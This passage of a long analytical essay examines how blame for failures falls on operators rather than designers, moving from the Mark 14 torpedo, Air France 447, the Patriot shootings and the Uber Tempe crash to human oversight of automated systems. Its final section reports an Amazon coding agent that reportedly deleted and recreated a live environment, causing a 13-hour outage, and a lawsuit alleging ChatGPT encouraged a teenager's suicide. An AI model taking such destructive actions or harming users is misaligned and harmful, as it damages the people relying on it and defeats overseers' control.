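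Hindsight also makes people think they have less to learn from a failure. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), his retrospective on the 1975 paper, Fischhoff describes underestimating how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence. A commander who thinks any competent captain would have hit the target has little reason to check the torpedo for defects.

But hindsight bias works against whomever the investigator is already examining, so it does not explain why the blame goes to the operator rather than the designer. Once a torpedo has failed a drop test, its designers look as careless as the captains did before, and readers of the Mark 14's history probably judge the Bureau of Ordnance too harshly for the same reason. Hindsight bias also fits the two crashes better than the torpedo or the rifle. Nobody accused submarine captains of failing to foresee a disaster. The captains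 and the Bureau disagreed about how deep the torpedoes were running, which a measurement could settle.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People also judge a decision more harshly when it turns out badly, even if they know exactly what the risks were. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had heart pain that stopped him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8 per cent of patients. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated the decision at 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and at −0.05 when the man died.

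Across seven such pairs, the decision with the good outcome scored 0.70 higher on average. The students read both versions of each case, placed far apart in the list, and some remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. They rated the two decisions equally in 46 per cent of the comparisons, rated the one with the good outcome higher in 44 per cent, and rated the one with the bad outcome higher in 9 per cent. They knew the risk of death in both versions, so hindsight about the odds cannot explain the difference. In later experiments, Baron and Hershey found the same bias in judgements of gambles with money. Students who considered the question felt that outcomes should not count, but they still let outcomes affect their ratings.

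This result has held up better than Fischhoff's, at least in the one large replication. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart case to 692 people online and found effects of 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the doctor or the patient had made the decision. The effect was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count. Each person saw only one version, which is closer to real life because an investigator rarely sees the flight on which another pilot did the same thing and landed safely.

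The effects of hindsight bias and outcome bias may also add together. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that the two had independent effects, so an investigator who avoids one could still be affected by the other.

Operators at the Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island nuclear plants made much the same decision to cut back the cooling water, but only those at Three Mile Island, where the core overheated, were faulted by a presidential commission. A ruined reactor deserves a larger inquiry than a near miss, but the outcome does not make the operators' decision any worse.

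Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the person judging it does not know what the decision-maker knew. A commander who hears only that a torpedo missed may reasonably suspect the captain. But the miss is also evidence that the torpedo was faulty, and what the commander does next depends partly on who investigates the complaint.

### Who investigates the complaint

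In the first weeks of the war, submarines defending Luzon in the Philippines fired at least 96 Mark 14 torpedoes in 45 attacks but sank only three ships, according to Matthews. The crews' complaints went to the Bureau of Ordnance, which could accept them only by admitting that its own design had failed. The Bureau could resist in good faith, because its engineers knew far more about torpedoes than the crews did and believed their test results.

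Matthews also suggests that officers outside the Bureau were reluctant to challenge it because it was powerful and leading it was a route to higher command. This is plausible, but he takes it from a television documentary that names nobody who kept quiet for that reason. More usefully, he argues that an independent evaluation under realistic conditions would have kept the torpedo from going to war with its three defects.

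Organisations sometimes investigate their own equipment well. The psychologists at Wright Field worked for the Army Air Forces, but they had not designed the cockpits and had no reputation to lose if the controls were badly placed. The board on welded ships included the bodies that had ordered and approved them, but still found serious faults in the design. Frankford Arsenal reported honestly on the M16's powder, but its findings did not quickly change what the Army issued. Independence from the designer helps, but someone with the power to change the equipment also has to act on the findings.

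Lockwood was not neutral either, since he had his own captains to defend. But his net firings were persuasive because anyone on either side could measure the height of a hole in a net.

Investigators also often have much better evidence about the operator than about the equipment. A torpedo that misses its target sinks, but the captain returns with a patrol report that his superiors can criticise. The operator's action is also the last visible event before many failures, while the design decision may have been made years earlier. In Dobbe's summary, Leveson objects that explaining accidents as a chain of events singles out technical faults, engineering work and operators' errors and overlooks wider causes. An investigator who works backwards along such a chain reaches the operator early and can easily stop there.

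Once a failure is labeled operator error, that label determines which department receives the case. The Army Air Forces, for example, sent cases of pilot error to departments that could not change the cockpit controls.

Retraining is also usually cheaper and quicker than redesign, so it can be sensible to try it first even when the operator is probably not at fault. In a hypothetical case, retraining costs 1 unit and redesign costs 20, only one of them will work, and an official is 90 per cent sure that the design is to blame. If he retrains first, he spends 1 plus a 90 per cent chance of 20 more, an average of 19. If he redesigns first, he spends 20 plus a 10 per cent chance of 1 more, an average of 20.1.

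The answer changes if equipment keeps failing while the wrong remedy is tried. Suppose those failures add 2 units to the cost whenever the first remedy is wrong. Retraining first then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.9 × 22, or 20.8, which is more than the 20 + 0.1 × 3, or 20.3, for redesigning first. The official pays for the redesign out of his own budget, but the crews suffer the extra failures, so he may well leave those failures out of his calculation. He may also never check whether the retraining worked. The Army's cleaning campaign for the M16 was a reasonable first step in late 1966, but it would have been more useful if the Army had compared clean rifles with dirty ones during the campaign.

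### Dekker, Leveson and the need for accountability

According to Dobbe, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker thinks hindsight leads investigators to concentrate on what the operator did wrong and neglect what was logical to do in the circumstances. For the Chinook, Dekker's approach would mean asking what two careful pilots might have seen and believed that made flying on seem reasonable. Day refused to consider that question. Leveson goes further and traces operators' errors to the environment they work in.

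One objection to Leveson's argument is that it would leave nobody accountable. If the environment causes every error, it also causes the drunk gunner's, and an army that excused him would soon see more gunners drinking. The argument would also excuse designers. Newport's engineers worked for years with little money and few torpedoes to spare for tests, and the officer who chose the M16's new powder needed 150 million cartridges in a year. A critic who uses the argument to defend the crews but condemns the engineers as careless is applying it inconsistently.

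The objection shows that operators sometimes deserve blame, but Leveson's lesson is about how to reduce errors, and it can be right whatever anyone deserves. Discipline is also part of an operator's environment. The threat of punishment can deter people from choosing to drink on duty or skip an inspection, but it cannot stop a tired copilot from confusing two switches that feel the same. It can also do harm. Submarine captains who feared punishment put false details in their reports, which made the torpedo's faults harder to find.

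Investigators could judge an operator more fairly by giving the same information to several others with the same training, without telling them what happened, and seeing what they do. If most of them make the same choice, the first operator was probably not unusually careless. Withholding the outcome matters because Fischhoff found that people who knew an outcome could not reliably ignore it. For the Osprey, investigators could have put crews in a simulator behind a leader who was descending too fast and counted how many broke off the landing. The simulator could not reproduce the roll that killed Brow and Gruber, but investigators only needed to see what crews did before the roll.

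Comparing soldiers with each other would not reveal a bad habit they all share. If a whole company has stopped cleaning its rifles, no soldier will appear to be at fault, even though all of them know better. In that case, the sergeant is probably the person to question.

### Six misses by one crew and by four

A commander who judges each crew separately can miss a defect even if he is fair. In an invented example, a torpedo hits 40 per cent of the time if its design is sound and 10 per cent if it is defective. Before the war, the commander thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the design is defective. One crew then fires six torpedoes, and all of them miss.

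If the torpedo is sound, the chance of six misses is 0.6⁶, or about 4.7 per cent. If it is defective, the chance is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Combining these with the commander's starting estimate, the probability of a defect is

(0.1 × 0.531) / (0.1 × 0.531 + 0.9 × 0.047) ≈ 0.56.

A single bad patrol should therefore raise his estimate from 10 per cent to about 56 per cent, easily enough to justify a test.

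Suppose he also believes that 30 per cent of crews are poor and hit only 10 per cent of the time with a sound torpedo. For simplicity, every crew hits 10 per cent of the time with a defective one. The chance that a randomly chosen crew misses six times with a sound torpedo is now 0.7 × 0.047 + 0.3 × 0.531, or about 19 per cent. The same six misses therefore raise the probability of a defect to only about 24 per cent. The most likely explanation, at about 63 per cent, is a poor crew with a sound torpedo. The commander is not careless or unfair if he relieves the captain, though he has probably misdiagnosed the problem if the torpedo is defective.

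Three more crews then come home, each with six misses. If the commander judges each crew separately, he concludes each time that the crew is probably poor. But he believes that only 30 per cent of crews are poor, so the chance that all four would be poor is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent. Each crew's result favours a defect by a factor of about 2.8. Multiplied together, the four results favour it by a factor of about 59, which raises the probability of a defect to about 87 per cent. The other three patrols also lower the probability that the first crew is poor, from about 71 per cent on its own record to about 37 per cent.

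Wrongly blaming one crew also makes the commander more likely to wrongly blame the next, because he comes to expect poor crews and treats their misses as weaker evidence of a defect. Suppose he relieves several captains and raises his estimate of the share of poor crews to 60 per cent. If he still starts from a 10 per cent chance of a defect, the next crew's six misses raise it to only 15 per cent.

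The calculation holds only if the crews' results are independent. If all four learned to aim from the same bad instructor, their four patrols provide little more evidence than one. The commander also needs to know how many crews did not fail. If the torpedo were sound and 30 per cent of crews were poor, about 8 crews in 40 would miss six times in a row, compared with about 21 if it were defective. If only these four crews out of 40 missed every shot, that would be evidence that the torpedo was sound. The number of successful crews was hard to establish in 1942 because the crews' counts of hits were unreliable.

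Secrecy made it harder to pool the results. Matthews writes that submarine patrol reports went only to people who needed to know, so a large part of the Navy did not learn how serious the torpedo problem was. Lockwood's net avoided most of these problems, because a crew's aim has no effect on how deep a torpedo runs. The Navy learned more about depth from a few shots through the net than from hundreds of torpedoes fired in combat.

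### How often the blame is wrong

Counting only famous cases is misleading, just as counting only the crews who failed would mislead the commander. People remember the Mark 14 and the M16 largely because the operators had a good case, and hardly anyone writes a book about a crew that was rightly blamed for bad aim. Suppose that inquiries blame operators for 600 failures and are right about 540 of them. The other 60 include five scandals that produce hearings, books and apologies. A reader who knew only about those five would think that blaming the operator is always a mistake, although in this invented example it is right nine times out of ten.

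Cases where equipment is wrongly blamed for operators' mistakes attract even less attention. A crew may blame its torpedo for its own poor shooting, and engineers may spend a year redesigning a sound part. The famous cases can show how wrongful blame happens and what kind of evidence corrects it, but not how common it is.

To estimate how often operators are wrongly blamed, researchers would need every failure that a service recorded over a fixed period, along with the first official explanation as written at the time. Independent engineers would then re-examine a random sample, including cases in which the operator had never complained, preferably without knowing whom the first inquiry had blamed. They would need realistic tests, and a category for cases like the Chinook in which nobody can establish the cause. They would also have to re-examine some failures that the service had blamed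 on equipment, to count the mistakes that favoured operators. If 10 out of 100 randomly chosen findings against operators turned out to be wrong, the true rate would probably be between 5 and 18 per cent.

This would be much easier with new failures than with old ones, because the equipment would still exist. The closest older example is the official study of fractures in welded ships, which covered minor cracks as well as disasters. But it examined the causes of the fractures and did not record whom the yards first blamed for each one.

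### Delay from blame and delay from other causes

Blaming the operator delays a diagnosis when it stops someone from running a test they could have run. By that standard, it probably delayed the Navy's diagnosis of the torpedo's depth fault by up to five months. Lieutenant Commander Walker's team inspected the crews at Pearl Harbor in late January 1942 and, according to Matthews, fired no test shots. Lockwood's test that June needed only a submarine, a fishing net and a few torpedoes, all of which the Navy could have found in January. The argument over trim took another six weeks.

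The shortage of torpedoes is a weak excuse for the lack of testing in those months. Submarines had used more than 800 torpedoes by the time of Lockwood's test, and ten test shots would have been little more than 1 per cent of that number. Matthews also points out that Newport could have tested the contact exploder without using up a torpedo, by dropping a dummy warhead from a crane. Shortage explains more of the neglect before the war, when money was scarce and each torpedo was expensive. Secrecy around the magnetic exploder also helps explain the neglect in that period.

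Masking accounts for part of the 13 months after August 1942. After Nimitz ordered crews to disconnect the magnetic trigger in June 1943, specialists needed only about three months to find and correct the contact exploder fault that the trigger had helped to hide. But masking mainly delays people who wait for combat to reveal the defects one by one. A test with a crane would have exposed the weak contact exploder in 1941, even with the other two defects still in place. The Bureau had less reason to run such a test while it thought that poor crews explained the failures. Some of the delay therefore required both masking and blame, so it makes no sense to divide those months between them, just as it makes no sense to divide the M16's jams between the dirt and the chamber.

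The Army's emphasis on cleaning may have delayed the diagnosis of the M16's faults by about six months. The first technical team blamed poor maintenance in late 1966, and the second team found the pitted chambers the following spring. Colt's was already fitting the heavier buffer during those months, so the cleaning campaign did not delay every repair. The Army had been slow to supply chamber brushes since 1963, before anyone in Vietnam was blaming soldiers.

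Suspicion of the welders delayed the ships' repair very little, if at all. The yards received orders to round off the hatch corners while people were still arguing about the welds. Better steel took much longer because engineers had to learn which steel was safe before the mills could make it.

In the 16 years after the Osprey crash, blaming the pilots mostly delayed justice for them rather than the diagnosis, because the Navy had started working on the danger of fast descents long before Work wrote his letter. Nobody can say whether the finding against Tapper and Cook delayed a diagnosis of the Chinook crash, because the wreckage and the helicopter's few surviving records may never have contained enough evidence for one.

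## People who supervise automated systems

The submarine captains, welders and wartime pilots were doing the work they were blamed for. With automation, many operators instead watch a machine do the work and step in if it goes wrong. Their typical error is to do nothing or to act too late. This looks much like carelessness, because a recording may show a person sitting still while the machine fails.

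### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but leave him the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. These tend to be the hardest tasks, including taking over when the automatic system fails. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

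An experienced operator changing a plant's output by hand makes few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may control the plant like a beginner when he takes over. By then something is probably already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. He also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but a supervisor in an emergency may have only seconds.

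More reliable machines give the supervisor even less practice at handling failures. Suppose an automatic system fails once in 10,000 hours and an operator watches it for 2,000 hours a year. He will face a failure about once in five years. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable, the average gap becomes 50 years, longer than his career. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

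Watching is also hard in itself. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

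If a computer makes decisions faster than a person could, and from more information, a supervisor cannot check each one as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task when the computer was given the job because human judgement was not good enough. People who check the work of coding tools and AI agents may face a similar difficulty.

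Automation can still make a system much safer. Suppose a manually controlled system has 100 accidents a year, 60 of them involving operator error. After automation it has 20, and in 16 of those a supervisor failed to step in. Accidents involving an operator's failure have fallen from 60 to 16, but their share of all accidents has risen from 60 to 80 per cent. Someone who saw only the percentages would think the operators had got worse.

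### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) calls operators who absorb the blame for an automated system "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The blamed operator similarly protects the system's reputation, whether by accident or by design.

One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measured airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode in which the computer no longer prevented a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. One pilot pulled the nose up, but recovering from a stall requires pushing it down.

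The equipment made the error harder to correct. At one point the angle was so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to cause the alarm. Neither pilot could feel how the other was moving his control stick. Two of the three pilots had flown mostly highly automated Airbuses, which gave them little practice flying by hand. The official French report described problems with training and system feedback as well as the crew's responses, but American news outlets emphasised the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block the sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

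Elish compares such cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six massive overdoses in the 1980s. When technicians entered certain commands quickly, a software error made the machine indicate that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so they gave more. Newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain, and the machine had clearly failed to work as designed.

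A supervisor is therefore more likely to become a moral crumple zone if the accident is public from the start, there were visible signs of trouble, and the machine technically did what its designers intended. Official rules can add to the risk. American aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot is left to blame if the handover then goes wrong.

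Elish's concept describes who gets blamed, but not how much blame they deserve. The Air France crew had more than four minutes between the first failure and the impact, and recovering from a stall is a basic flying skill. They did make an error, even though the warnings and their lack of practice made it more likely.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose radar tracks approaching objects and whose computer classifies them. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft. In March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between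 these incidents, an American F-16 pilot found that a radar was tracking him and fired at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

The Patriot's computer classified objects largely by how they flew. As the Tornado descended towards its airfield, its flight matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, thought these criteria were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The battery also sent an electronic signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed without warning its crew.

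The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They had trained to recognise general types of threat, but not to identify false alarms. The battery was operating without its full communications equipment, so the crew had little outside information to check against the screen. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

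The British board identified several causes, including the classification criteria, the crew's training, the rules for firing, the identification equipment and the control of the airspace. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance throughout the war. It found that the identification equipment had worked badly and that batteries did not share enough information. It also found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software, an approach suited to a heavy missile attack.

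The task force counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights in the war. Suppose that the computer correctly identified every missile but mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would have raised about four false alarms along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. In a heavy attack of 900 missiles, with the same number of flights, fewer than one alarm in 200 would have been false. If an enemy has no anti-radiation missiles, every alarm for one is false. Whether a crew should trust an alarm therefore depends on the number of real threats as well as on the software.

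Neither report put the main blame on the crews, although they could have held fire. The Patriot cases therefore show that official inquiries don't always turn the nearest operator into a moral crumple zone. The American task force recommended giving operators more control. By Bainbridge's argument, this would help little if operators still had one minute to decide, the same screen and no practice at questioning what it showed.

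### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to monitor the car and brake in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed her looking down until just before the impact. Within days, according to Elish, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

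The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found in its final report in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

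The software did not recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms. It had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the self-driving system was in control. Uber relied on the safety driver to act in emergencies, but the car gave her almost no warning.

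Vasquez told investigators that she had been looking at the self-driving system's display. The board found instead that her mobile phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and police said she had probably been streaming a television show. At about 43 miles per hour, the car travelled roughly 108 metres in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard could have stopped in about 55 metres. These figures don't account for the dark, which would have made Herzberg harder to see, but the board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid her or reduce the impact.

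The board gave the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Cameras recorded the drivers, but the company seldom checked whether they were watching the road, and it had no adequate way to deal with drivers' complacency. The board also cited Arizona's weak oversight of the tests and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

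Prosecutors charged only the driver. In March 2019 a county prosecutor decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Another prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had a brake pedal and probably enough time to use it, and if the board is right about the phone, she had neglected the one task she was there to do. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking away. The recordings of Uber's other drivers could have shown whether her behavior was unusual.

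### Experiments on shared blame

The Tempe crash does not show whether people generally blame the driver more than the car, because the driver may have deserved more blame. In an experiment, researchers can have both make the same error. Awad and Levine (2020) report five studies in which Americans read about a car that killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver meant to correct the first one's mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

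In one kind of story, both drivers made a mistake. The main driver kept the car in its lane, heading for a pedestrian, and the second driver failed to swerve. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame, from 0 to 100. In the first three studies they also rated how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

| Study | People | Scenario | Extra blame on the human |
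|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Both drivers fail to avoid a pedestrian | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | The same | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | Both fail to swerve from five pedestrians towards one | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | As in Study 1, but written as a news report | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | The same news report, with a nationally representative sample | 2.6 points |

The participants did not excuse machines in general. In other stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into a pedestrian. The second driver got most of the blame, and the amount did not reliably differ between humans and machines. In Study 2, a machine driving alone that failed to avoid a pedestrian scored 75.6, and a human driving alone scored 75.7.

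*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the research, gives the average blame ratings for each type of car. In Study 1, when two machines shared the driving and both erred, they received an average rating of 68. A machine that shared the driving with a human received about 55. A human who shared it with a machine received about 75, compared with 74 for a human who shared it with another human. A machine was therefore blamed about 13 points less when its co-driver was human, while a human was blamed barely more when the co-driver was a machine. This fits only half of Elish's metaphor, because the human's presence protected the machine from some blame, but that blame did not shift to the human.

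The third study's result is less certain than the others. In the 2018 version, Awad and colleagues reported no significant difference between human and machine in this study. In the published version, they left out the ratings of the car's programmer and reported a small difference. They may have had good reasons for this, but a result that depends on leaving out those ratings is weak.

The fifth study gives the best estimate for the American public, because the first four recruited people through an online site for paid tasks. Its effect was only 2.6 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The fourth study, which used the same news report, found an effect four times as large. People in 33 of the fifth study's 40 demographic groups blamed the human more on average, so the direction of the effect was fairly consistent.

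Awad and Levine predict that juries will tend to absolve manufacturers when both driver and car make mistakes, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. A result of 2.6 points is weak support for these conclusions. Even in the first study, the machine's average rating was above 50 when it shared control with a human. The participants also knew the stories were invented and judged them alone, without hearing lawyers or expert witnesses.

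In August 2025, a Miami jury decided a case in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone, and his car went through a junction and killed a woman. As the experiments would suggest, the jury blamed the driver more, giving him two-thirds of the responsibility and Tesla one-third. But it also ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

*Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 2,677 people read about accidents where one vehicle was not at fault. Participants judged that vehicle's manufacturer more liable when the vehicle was self-driving than when a human was driving it, apparently because they more readily imagined how a self-driving car might have avoided the accident. No human shared control with the self-driving car, so the result does not directly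 contradict Awad and Levine. People may blame a manufacturer too much when its car drives alone and too little when a human supervises it.

### When a supervisor can be responsible

Some supervisors are negligent. A safety driver who watches a television show while the car drives itself has done something wrong, however badly her employer designed the job.

There is also good reason to make a named person answer for what a machine does. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society in the same way. Devitt (2022) goes further on war, arguing that soldiers and commanders must keep responsibility for their decisions because war is a political act. A commander who knows he will have to explain a civilian's death has a reason to refuse a system he does not understand.

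Naming someone as the supervisor of an automated system does not give that person control over it. Devitt argues that people are morally blameworthy only if they understood the situation, were able to intervene and were free to make their own decision. People who lacked information are not to blame unless they kept themselves uninformed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly say that a person overseeing an AI system must be able to recognise when action is needed and to take it. They warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, so many organisations will have to appoint people to do this work.

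These conditions lead to different conclusions about the Patriot and Tempe cases. The Patriot crew could have held fire, but they had only a minute and their information was wrong. Vasquez could have seen the road by looking up, and the board thought she would have had time to act, so it is fair to blame her more than the Patriot crew. Her share of the blame does not reduce Uber's. Her managers had months to consider the risk and could have put the second operator back at any time.

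Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that a duty should be achievable with the abilities and support a person has. They call it unrealistic to expect a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. A company that assigns such a duty has made its own error, even if no accident has happened yet.

What operators do about a failure should depend on how much time they have. Bainbridge thought operators could shut down a process by hand if it could safely be left for several minutes while they worked out what was wrong. For somewhat faster failures, they need frequent practice on a realistic simulator. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system.

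Employers can also control risks that a supervisor cannot. Suppose each safety driver looks away from the road 20 per cent of the time. If an employer assigns two drivers and they watch independently, both will be looking away only 4 per cent of the time. A driver working alone would have to cut her lapses by four-fifths to match that, which may be more than any threat of punishment could achieve. The benefit of a second driver will be smaller if the two distract each other, or if each relies on the other to watch.

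The person named as responsible could therefore be the manager who decides how many people watch the system and for how long. Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight, in which some people correct individual errors as they happen and others look for patterns over time and change the system. The manager could test this arrangement by introducing unannounced failures in a simulator and counting how many the supervisors catch.

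## Whether AI failures are being blamed on users

In 2025 and 2026, several companies attributed failures of their AI systems to human mistakes. Amazon blamed its own engineers, Meta blamed a partner firm, and OpenAI, after a teenager's death, cited his misuse of ChatGPT. Each explanation left out part of what the AI system had done, though none was plainly false. These cases show that companies do blame people for failures involving AI systems, but they don't show how often this happens or how often the companies are wrong.

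### Amazon's coding tool

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, used the company's coding tool Kiro to change a live system. Kiro is an agent, a program that can take a series of actions on a user's behalf. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report citing four people familiar with the matter. They said Kiro had determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage, mainly in China.

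When the newspaper published this in February 2026, Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions that controls what a person or program may change, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon also said the outage had affected only a service for tracking costs in one of its 39 regions, and it called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. An AWS spokesperson gave the same explanation in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

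The two accounts are compatible. Kiro may have deleted the environment, and it could do so only because somebody had given it too much access. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. By that test, the permissions and the deletion were both causes. Gizmodo made much the same point, that a person could have made this error but an AI agent did.

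Amazon's statement is easier to defend as a claim about duty than as a claim about cause. Porter and colleagues distinguish between causing an event, having a duty because of one's role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. They think an AI system can cause harm but cannot owe anyone a duty. Somebody at Amazon had to answer for the permissions, and "the AI did it" would have been a poor excuse. But "not AI" reads as a claim about cause, and that claim is probably wrong.

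Amazon could find out how much Kiro contributed by recreating the environment with the same faulty permissions, then giving the same request to Kiro 100 times and to a group of engineers. If Kiro deleted the environment in 20 runs and the engineers almost never did, the permissions would explain why Kiro was able to delete it but not why it tried to.

Amazon also called it a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved. Suppose 30 per cent of changes to live systems go through AI tools. If those changes are no riskier than others, 30 per cent of the outages that changes cause will involve AI by chance. If they are three times as risky, the share will be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 per cent. One outage is therefore weak evidence for either view. Amazon could test this claim by comparing outages per thousand changes made with and without AI tools.

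After the outage, Amazon required a second engineer to review access to live systems. That precaution makes sense whether the engineer or Kiro was at fault, so it does not show which of them Amazon's investigators blamed. Amazon makes Kiro and employs the engineers who used it, much as the Bureau of Ordnance designed the Mark 14 torpedo and judged the complaints about it. But Amazon also loses money when its systems go down, which gives it a stronger reason than the Bureau had to find the cause, regardless of what it says publicly.

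### The retail outages of March 2026

A second dispute followed within weeks. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that stopped shoppers from checking out. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents going back months, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. According to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, the notes also listed the use of generative AI tools whose safeguards were "not yet fully established" as a contributing factor.

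Amazon replied that AI-written code had caused none of the outages and that only one had involved AI tools. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless wrote that "the cause was unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

That is hard to accept. If the wrong advice had come from a printed manual, an investigator would have listed the manual among the causes, as the Navy's investigators did when they criticised the Osprey's thin manual. Amazon may have meant that AI was not the reason a single mistake affected so many customers. That separate question is probably more useful for preventing the next outage, but the advice is still relevant.

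The engineer's share of the blame depends partly on what the tool showed him. He could have checked the advice in a minute if the tool linked to the wiki page and gave the page's date, but if it presented the advice as current fact, its design largely caused his mistake.

Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions. Amazon's internal document also changed, and Roytburg treats the deletion as an attempt to hide the answer. That is possible, but people also delete things from drafts because they are wrong. The executive in charge of the retail infrastructure did write to staff that safeguards for generative AI were incomplete, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems. Amazon denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools.

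### OpenAI and Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September, according to TechSpot, and later confided suicidal thoughts to it. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him to take his own life.

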